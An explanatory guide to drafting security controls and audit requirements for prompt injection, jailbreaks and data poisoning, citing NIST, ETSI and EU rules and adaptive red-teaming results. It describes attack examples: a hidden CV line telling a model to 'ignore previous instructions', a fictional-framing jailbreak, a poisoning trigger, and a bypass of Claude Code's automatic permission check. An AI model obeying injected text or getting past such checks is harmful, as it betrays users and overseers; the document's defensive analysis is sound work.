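# Writing security controls for AI threats that lack reliable mitigations

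## Security controls and three AI threats they cannot reliably prevent

A security control is a safeguard that a law, a contract or an organisation's own policy requires or recommends, such as encrypting stored files or installing software updates on time. The term also refers to the written text that states the safeguard. Standards bodies collect these texts in control catalogs. One widely used catalog is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it for federal agencies, and private organisations may use it voluntarily. No catalog fits every system, so agencies and industries publish overlays, which select controls from a catalog and adapt them to one kind of system. An assessor, who may be one auditor or a firm, then judges whether the controls are in place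 and working.

A security control works only if an organisation can do what the text requires and an assessor can check it. Requirements to prevent prompt injection, jailbreaks or data poisoning do not meet these conditions, because no safeguard yet reliably prevents these attacks on AI systems. If a standards body nevertheless writes "prevent prompt injection", no organisation can meet the requirement literally, and a loose reading lets an organisation pass by showing that it bought a filter.

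### From the text of a control to an audit finding

Installing updates is an ordinary control, covered in SP 800-53 by SI-2, Flaw Remediation. The organisation must identify, report and correct flaws in its systems; test updates before installing them; install security-relevant updates within a set time of their release; and make this work part of its configuration management, the process for tracking changes. Each organisation sets the time limit itself, filling in a bracketed placeholder in the catalog that reads "organization-defined time period". In the 2020 text, NIST explains that the right period varies with factors such as the severity of the flaw and how much risk the organisation will accept.

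FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, publishes its own selections from the catalog. It calls them baselines, but they serve as an overlay for cloud services. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* includes SI-2 in the Class B, C and D baselines and adds an instruction to follow FedRAMP's own rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities. It leaves out SI-2(5), an optional addition under which updates install automatically.

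The assessor works from a companion volume, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), or SP 800-53A. NIST describes its procedures as a way to verify that controls exist, meet their stated objectives and achieve the outcomes the organisation wants. Suppose a hospital has written thirty days into the blank in SI-2. The assessor reads the hospital's policy, asks the administrators how they learn of new updates, then picks forty servers from the inventory and compares installation dates with release dates. Thirty-seven were updated in time, but three waited between forty and seventy days. The assessor's finding lists the three servers, the part of SI-2 that the hospital breached and the evidence. The hospital then has to fix the problem or explain why it cannot.

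When NIST announced the draft of SP 800-53A, it wrote that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results". SI-2 is still easy to assess, because the assessor can check whether an installation date falls within the thirty days.

### The three attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text himself, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its instructions and approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a line to his CV, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to ignore previous instructions and approve him for interview.

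A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused a nerve gas recipe might ask instead for a thriller chapter in which a chemist talks an apprentice through the work. Jailbreaks and direct injections can look alike because in both cases a user types a crafted message. An injection redirects the application to a task the attacker chooses, while a jailbreak gets past a refusal, and a single message can do both.

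Data poisoning means planting malicious examples in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. An attacker might publish code samples in which a particular comment always comes before a faulty password check. A coding assistant trained on those samples could write the faulty check whenever a programmer uses that comment.

| Attack | Who the attacker is | What he can reach | When the harm appears |
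|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user of the application | The input box and, through the model, any tool it operates | Usually in the same session |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, who needs no account | A document, email or web page that the model will read | When the model reads it, perhaps days later and in another person's session |
| Jailbreak | A user of the model | The input box | When the model answers, and again when he uses the answer |
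| Data poisoning | Anyone able to add to the training data, including a supplier or an insider | The data, before training | After release, possibly only when a trigger appears |

These differences determine which controls are worth requiring. The candidate with the doctored CV has no account for the recruiter to suspend, so the recruiter has to apply controls to their own system, mainly by limiting what the model may do after it reads the CV. A jailbreaker has an account or a session, which the provider can monitor and close if the model runs on the provider's servers. However, restricting the model's tools does little against a jailbreaker, because the answer itself is harmful and nobody can take it back after he has read it.

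An attacker may poison the training data long before the victim buys the model. The organisation that deploys a model often did not train it and has never seen the data. A control that binds only that organisation therefore does not cover the developer that trained the model, which is best placed to keep bad data out.

### Why SQL injection has a preventive control and prompt injection has none

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in a December 2025 post that it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, which security professionals have known about for nearly thirty years. Many of them approach prompt injection this way.

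SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A careless program builds its command by pasting in whatever the user typed. For a customer named Smith, the result is harmless:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a name, and the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early, so the database treats the rest of his text as part of the command. Since 1 = 1 is true for every row, the database returns everybody's orders.

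Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without the name, so a quotation mark in the name can't change that structure. It looks for a customer called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. As David C puts it, the database engine can never interpret what the attacker types as an instruction. A control can therefore simply require parameterised queries, and an assessor can read the code to check whether the program still builds any command by pasting input into it.

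David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. That may understate the problem, since the large MOVEit data theft of 2023 began with an SQL injection flaw. But such flaws result from a programmer's omission, and the fix is known.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Nothing in this process separates instructions from data. A developer can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but whether the model treats it that way still depends on prediction.

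Researchers have tried several defenses against prompt injection. David C lists detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize real instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, and marking for the model which part is data. He argues that these all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He grants that they can lower the odds of a successful attack, and cites work at Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder. He has less faith in blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

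Instead of the SQL comparison, David C proposes the confused deputy, an older idea in computer security. A deputy is a program with more privileges than the person it works for, and it is confused when that person tricks it into using them for his benefit. In the textbook case, a compiler (a program that translates source code) has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler use the user's own permissions when it saves the user's output. David C sees no such fix for a large language model (LLM), which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". Its designers can make an attack less likely and less damaging, but the organisation has to manage the residual risk. If the system's security cannot tolerate that risk,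 he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

This argument rests on how current models work, and David C hedges it in places, saying it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a complete mitigation. Somebody may yet build a model that keeps instructions and data apart internally. Until then, no supplier can meet a requirement to separate them inside the model.

Ordinary code can still prevent specific consequences. If the recruiter's model has no permission to send invitations, a hidden line in a CV cannot make it send one, although the line can still raise the candidate's score. David C therefore wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which are restrictions that code or permissions enforce independently of the model's judgement.

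His advice about poor use cases is easy for a control writer to overlook, because a control normally takes the system's existence for granted. Injected text can spoil a summary in a system that summarises incoming email for a clerk, but it can move money in a system that reads email from strangers and pays the attached invoices. A company that can neither bear that loss nor limit it with ordinary code should leave the model out of the payment system.

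### Why jailbreaks and poisoning resist prevention too

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusal. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but it learns from a limited number of examples, and users can phrase a request in an unlimited number of ways. The model usually retains the knowledge it withholds. A filter that checks questions and answers helps, but it is often a model itself and can also miss harmful content. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words, and no filter can remove that difficulty. A developer could end jailbreaks by making the model refuse everything. Less extreme restrictions stop more attackers but also turn away more legitimate users.

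Poisoning is hard to prevent because both the bad data and its effects are hard to find. Large models learn from more text than any staff could read, much of it from the open web, and a poisoned sample may look harmless on its own. After training, a tester cannot inspect the model's billions of parameters to see what it learned from which sample. If the bad behaviour depends on a trigger, ordinary tests miss it because they don't include the trigger.

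Small datasets are easier to control. A firm that adapts a model with two thousand of its own records can decide who may write to the file that holds them, and an assessor can check the permissions. But those permissions don't protect the underlying model, which the firm probably got from someone else.

### How catalogs handled unpreventable threats before AI

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable, typically by flooding it with traffic. A defender cannot stop strangers from sending traffic, and some of it will look legitimate. NIST's control for such attacks, SC-5, therefore has the organisation choose whether to "protect against" or "limit" their effects, and does not require it to prevent the attacks themselves. The organisation then specifies the types of attack and the controls it will use against each. According to Open Security Architecture, NIST added the explicit choice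 between the two verbs in Revision 5 of the catalog.

Tarleton State University's *SC-5* fills in the control's blanks. The university keeps its networks behind layers of defence, uses redundant internet connections, and has firewalls that block inbound requests above "a reasonable threshold" and alert the administrators. An assessor can count the connections and trigger an alert, but the "reasonable" threshold is harder to audit because the clause doesn't give a number.

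The writer of an overlay can make the choice in advance. In Cloudaware's *SC-5 Denial-of-service Protection (L)(M)(H)*, a vendor's copy of a FedRAMP baseline, "protect against" is already selected for at least five named types of attack. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, which draws on a May 2026 version of the catalog, has no assigned value, so the cloud provider makes the choice.

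Under NIST's SI-3 control, an organisation must install mechanisms "to detect and eradicate malicious code" where data enters and leaves its systems. It must keep them up to date, scan at regular intervals, act on whatever they detect, and deal with false alarms. It may choose the kind of scanner and the response, but unlike SC-5, SI-3 does not let it choose a less demanding goal.

NIST acknowledges in the discussion that follows SI-3 that no scanner recognises all malicious code. Where detection methods cannot find the code, organisations rely on other controls, such as secure coding, trusted procurement and monitoring. But discussions explain controls without adding requirements, so an organisation can satisfy SI-3 with working, up-to-date scanners alone.

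NIST's test for such scanners has the same limit. Under SI-3(6), an optional addition, the organisation introduces known benign code into its system and verifies that the scanner detects it and that the detection is reported. Passing is good evidence that the scanner is running and that its alarms reach someone, but it provides no evidence about whether the scanner would detect code that nobody has seen before.

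Overlay writers can widen the gap between a control and the threat it is meant to address. The FBI's rules for criminal-justice data, as listed in myctrl.tools' *SI-3 Malicious Code Protection*, call for signature-based scanning at least daily. Signatures match known code, and NIST warns in its discussion that they may fail against code that changes as it replicates.

SC-5 and SI-3 are unchanged in the current release, 5.2.0 of August 2025. Neither is on NIST's list of changes for that release, which covers control discussions as well as the controls themselves, and FedRAMP's pages have the same requirements as the 2020 edition.

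Elsewhere in the catalog, NIST does require prevention outright. SC-7(10) reads "Prevent the exfiltration of information", which means the removal of data without permission, and requires the organisation to run exfiltration tests at an interval it chooses. An assessor can confirm that the tests took place and review their results, but cannot confirm that every route out of the system is closed.

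SA-20 comes closer to David C's advice about poor use cases. It covers critical components that an organisation cannot trust because there are "no viable security controls to adequately mitigate risk". NIST's remedy is to rebuild the component. An organisation that has no alternative supplier and decides against rebuilding can add other controls, such as closer auditing and tighter access to source code and system utilities. Since nobody knows how to rebuild a language model so that it cannot be confused, a control writer who follows SA-20 can only add these other controls or do without the model.

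SC-5 is a better pattern than SI-3 for controls on AI threats. A prompt injection control based on SC-5 would require the organisation to name the kinds of injection it expects (hidden instructions in incoming email, for instance), commit to limiting their effects, and list how it will do so, such as by denying the model permission to forward mail outside the company. A control based on SI-3 would require the organisation to install an injection detector and the assessor to confirm that it runs. The warning that detectors miss some attacks would appear only in the discussion, which is not binding. SC-5's weakness is that it does not specify how much the effects must be limited. An organisation could comply by naming one mild type of attack and one weak countermeasure, unless the control also states how large a reduction the organisation must show and by what test.

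## Measuring what a mitigation does before requiring it

The usual measure of a mitigation's effect is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed in a given test. This rate varies widely with the test. One research team published a rate below 2% against a defence called spotlighting, and another published a rate of 99%. The teams used different attacks and models, and apparently different versions of the defence. A control writer who knew only one of these results could require spotlighting as a near-complete fix or reject it as useless, and would lack good grounds for either decision.

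### How to run the test

The tester first specifies what the attacker can change, what he sees after each attempt, and how many attempts he gets. The job candidate who hides a line in his CV can change only that CV, and he learns only whether the recruiter invites him. A customer attacking a shop's chatbot sees every reply immediately and can keep trying. The recruiter also has to count attempts across all candidates, since a hundred doctored CVs amount to a hundred attempts.

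Next the tester chooses the attacks. A static test, which runs a fixed set of attack texts from a public benchmark, takes less effort. It is repeatable and useful for comparing two versions of a product, but the developer of a defence may have tuned it on the same texts. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others. In an adaptive attack, the tester uses knowledge of the defence to write the attack text, then revises it after seeing what gets through. Security testers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because such details leak.

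The tester then measures success, commonly as either the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The second measure grows with the number of attempts per scenario, so it means little unless the tester states that number.

The last thing to measure is how much the defence interferes with normal use. A filter that blocks every email stops all injections sent by email, but it also blocks legitimate messages. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore compares how much ordinary work the system completes with and without the defence. It also measures how often the system asks a person for approval and how much processing the defence adds.

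### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known adaptive test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

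In all four attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored the system's responses, and kept and revised the most promising candidates. In the search attack, a language model wrote the variations and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model also updated its weights based on what worked. The third attack used calculations from inside the target model, and the fourth used human competitors.

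The team tested seven of the defences against the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker's text arrives in the tools' output. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
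| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell instructions from data | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | A separate model flags suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 39% |
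| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the model's actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case. Data Sentinel hides a secret in a test prompt and checks whether the model can still repeat it after reading the suspect text. The Data Sentinel paper reported that this method missed almost nothing, but the reinforcement learning attack got past it every time. The same attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, both of which are jailbreak defences.

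More than 500 people entered the human competition, for $20,000 in prizes. Each competitor wrote a text for the model to come across during its task, watched the model's reasoning and actions, and tried again. The organisers did not tell competitors whether a defence was in place. By the team's account, the competitors beat all 40 challenges. People and the search attack both attempted 29 scenarios. The competitors together broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the competitors, since up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario that the search tried once. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

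These rates do not predict how often an attack on a real company will succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker ample computing power and, for the detectors, the detector's own confidence score after each attempt. The job candidate has neither, and for him the number of attempts matters more. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. A candidate cannot easily send 46 CVs, though a chatbot user can send 46 messages in an afternoon.

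PIGuard increased resistance but also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%. The team nevertheless considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The evaluation excluded designs such as CaMeL, which fix the model's plan before it reads untrusted text, because they would have blocked the attack by construction in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Spotlighting in two tests

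Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft introduced spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). It has three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a symbol throughout the text, for example between words. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can decode. In each version, the developer tells the model how to recognise the untrusted text and not to follow instructions in it.

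The team generated 1,000 documents containing variations on a single attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with one keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting cut the attack's success rate from about 60% to about 30%. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and to 8% when it answered questions about them. Encoding had the lowest rates, 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tests, but encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so the team recommended encoding only for stronger models.

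None of the 1,000 documents was an attempt to defeat spotlighting. Hines and colleagues recognized this gap and discussed how an attacker might respond. They advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can copy them into his own text. For datamarking, they suggested randomly changing the symbols and their positions. They wrote that spotlighting "is not perfectly secure against interference".

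Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting a year and a half later. They describe it as using delimiters, which suggests that they tested the version its inventors had advised against. Their 99% attack success rate is therefore strong evidence against delimiting and weaker evidence against random datamarking or encoding. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, spotlighting made almost no difference to the adaptive attack. On GPT-5 Mini, it lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. The team concluded that defences of this kind offer no improvement over an undefended model. The GPT-5 Mini result is an exception, but it may be due to chance, since separate runs of the search vary a good deal.

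A 2025 Google study, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, suggests why the technique might work well against stock phrases and badly against reworded ones. The researchers inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. They found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack phrases, which made the model less likely to read them as instructions. If that explanation is right, the markers disrupt particular wordings and do little to help the model distinguish data from instructions.

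According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft still uses spotlighting but combines it with hardened system prompts, a detector called Prompt Shields, and FIDES, which uses ordinary code to control where information can flow. A control could reasonably list spotlighting as one of several measures, but not with a claimed reduction from 50% to 2%, because that figure is for one simple attack on models from 2023.

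### Newer tests of defences

Tests from 2026 show the same gap between static and adaptive attacks, though often a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested existing defences on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well in the static test but let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The researchers were proposing their own defence, which gave them a motive to find weaknesses in the others, but the weaknesses they reported are milder than those Nasr and colleagues found.

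*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker over hundreds of rounds and more than 20,000 attacks. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that held was a filter in the application's ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it and let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the filter only had to catch secrets that the researchers had planted, and a program can search a reply for a known secret. It has no similar way to recognise an unfairly generous summary of a CV.

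Researchers disagree about whether adding detectors helps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that attackers have more trouble evading several detectors at once if each looks at a different kind of signal. It also describes a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat eight published injection defences more than half the time. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but those detectors mostly worked in the same way, so the result does not show whether dissimilar ones would do better.

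A control writer should also ask who carried out an adaptive test, because people who built a defence may not try hard or cleverly enough to break it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences against inputs that an attacker alters to make a machine learning model err. The developers of all 13 had attempted adaptive tests, but Tramer and colleagues circumvented every defence.

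### What developers report

Developers of large models publish some injection figures in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared documents from four large developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, Google published no injection results, and Meta used AgentDojo without counting repeated attempts.

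Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives results on a benchmark of indirect injection by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. Such figures soon go out of date as new models are released. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

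In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct attacks came from an automated attacker, which OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that it built because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. The 0.05% and 20.0% figures that a buyer might see in separate documents describe the same model under different attacks, with different numbers of attempts.

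Attack success rates also differ between uses of the same model. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model wrote code in a restricted setting. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. A requirement for an assistant that clicks through web forms cannot be based on the coding result.

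Outside testing has become easier to find. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's public tracker puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

Google DeepMind researchers then attacked Argon much harder in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). They used 16 copies of an attacking model, which shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts. Across 100 scenarios, these copies tried to make the target model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health reading during a tutoring booking. The researchers chose harmless actions so that the target could not pass the test just by recognising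 a crime. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 93% | 95% | 99% |

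The figures are the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. The weaker attacker never succeeded against Argon, which an organisation could easily mistake for immunity, but Argon succeeded in a third of the scenarios when it attacked itself. Any success rate will therefore become outdated, because attackers will get better models too.

Assessors will struggle to repeat tests like this one because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, few researchers release their attack code, for fear of misuse. The team could run only one public adaptive attacker, which broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's defences on. The team's own attacker broke 6 of the 80, using at most 25 queries per scenario, so an assessor with only the public tool would have reported a third as many weaknesses.

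### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate that Anthropic reported as a "meaningful risk", and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

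With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with Anthropic's measured figures. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
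| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

(That Opus 4.5 also reaches 63% after 100 attempts is a coincidence.)

The formula gives too high a figure in every row. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. For example, if 10 of 100 scenarios broke on 47% of attempts and the other 90 never broke, the average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%, as for Opus 4.5. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would have broken the 10 weak ones and none of the rest, so the measured rate would be 10%, not the 99% the formula gives.

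An attacker who learns raises the figure instead, since the attacker's later attempts are better than the first. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, Argon's 13% after 150 attempts would grow to about 26% after 320 if the chance of success per attempt stayed constant, but the measured figure was 34%. With 100 scenarios, this difference could partly be luck, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the formula matches the measured 90%. The effect of learning is clearer in a separate comparison, where letting the attacker save strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios raised its success within 150 attempts against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 65% to 95%.

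A control writer cannot calculate the attack success rate for a hundred attempts from a supplier's rate for one. Somebody has to measure it over a number of attempts that a real attacker could make.

### What a score of zero shows

Some tests end with no successful attack. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean result and is close to 3/n. After 300 trials without a success, the true rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker making 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

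According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a good result, but attacks could still succeed more often than the word "solved" suggests.

Repeating a scenario provides less evidence than testing a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode that Anthropic commissioned. Auto Mode is a setting in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, that replaces permission requests with an automatic check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00%. If the runs are treated as 720 independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4%. But if the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 trials, and the bound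 is about 4%.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger then attacked the same setting and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Both bounds were still correct, because they apply only to attacks like those in the test. Rehberger set up a website so that the model ran his file while making sensible attempts to complete an ordinary request. His attack contained no harmful instruction for the model to refuse. Testing a larger sample of hidden instructions would have lowered the bounds without including an attack like his.

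Willison (2026) draws a similar lesson from 6,000 failed attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Opus 4.6. He accepts that developers have made prompt injection much harder, but still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### Facts to collect before naming a mitigation

Before a control names a detector, a marking scheme or a particular model, its author should have the following from the supplier or an independent tester:

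- what the attacker in the test could change, what he saw after each attempt, and whether he knew the defence;
- the model version, the tools it could use, and which other safeguards were on;
- the success rate of the same attacks without the mitigation;
- the success rate at several numbers of attempts, including one that matches the real attacker, and whether it counts attempts or scenarios;
- the number of different scenarios, separately from the number of runs;
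- the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes with and without the mitigation;
- who ran the test, when, and whether an assessor can repeat it.

Suppliers are perhaps most likely to leave out the rate without the mitigation, and that omission can make a product look effective when it does nothing. In Nasr and colleagues' static test, GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack with no defence at all, so any filter a supplier added would also have scored 100%.

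## Choosing what the requirement demands

Good measurements of a mitigation still leave a control writer to decide what the organisation must do or show. Take the recruiter whose system uses a language model to score CVs. A requirement about instructions hidden in CVs could take any of five forms:

- an outcome: "The system shall resist instructions hidden in CVs."
- a measure: "The system shall screen every CV with an injection detector."
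- a limit on effects: "No text in a CV shall cause the system to send an invitation or open another candidate's file."
- a process or record: "The supplier shall attack the system with hidden instructions before each release and keep the results."
- disclosure: "The supplier shall tell the recruiter that hidden text can change a candidate's score."

A catalog could list any of these requirements under "prompt injection", and a supplier that passed an assessment against one of them could advertise a prompt injection control. But the outcome requirement is impossible to meet as written, and any supplier can meet the disclosure requirement without changing its code.

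### Requirements to resist the attack

An outcome requirement states a result and lets the organisation choose the method, which works when a method exists. For example, a catalog can demand that a thief be unable to read a stolen laptop's files, because encryption achieves that.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) contains an outcome requirement for which no such method exists. ETSI is a European standards body, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw conflicting standards. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators (the organisations that deploy a system) to ensure that the system's design and implementation let it "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

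ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. Prompt injection and jailbreaks fit this definition, and ETSI also classes data poisoning as an adversarial attack. ETSI does not define "withstand".

Two other provisions make the meaning of that word important. ETSI acknowledges in 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after an organisation has applied controls. When developers cannot resolve a security threat, 5.1.3-2 requires them to tell system operators about it.

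If a system withstands an attack only when the attack fails, these provisions conflict, and no system built on a language model could conform. A developer with an unresolved threat would already be in breach of 5.1.2-2, and 5.1.3-2 would require it to report that breach to its customers.

The provisions are consistent if withstanding an attack means limiting the harm, as a building can withstand an earthquake and still have cracked walls. Two details of the wording support this reading. The system must also withstand "AI system failure", which can't mean that it never fails. And ETSI defines the attack as one on a model, whereas 5.1.2-2 is about the whole system. On this reading, a CV scorer that obeys a hidden instruction could still conform if the rest of the system limits the damage.

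Under a weaker reading, an organisation could argue that it only has to design its system with attacks in mind. It could offer a threat analysis and a list of safeguards as proof. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 somewhat supports this argument because it lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls. An operator with a high risk tolerance could justify very little protection.

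The reading based on containing harm is the most sensible of the three, but ETSI does not state it explicitly in the standard. The organisation and its assessor should therefore agree in writing, before the assessment, on which attacks the system must withstand and which effects would count as failure. Otherwise the result could depend on the assessor, who could fail every system that uses a language model or pass them all.

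The EU's AI Act also states an outcome, but qualifies it. Article 15 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems and covers both conventional and AI-specific threats, as Standard Intelligence's *AI-Specific Threats* explains. Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient when unauthorised third parties exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Providers must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on AI-specific weaknesses, but only "where appropriate". A provider can therefore argue that detection and response are the appropriate measures when prevention is impossible.

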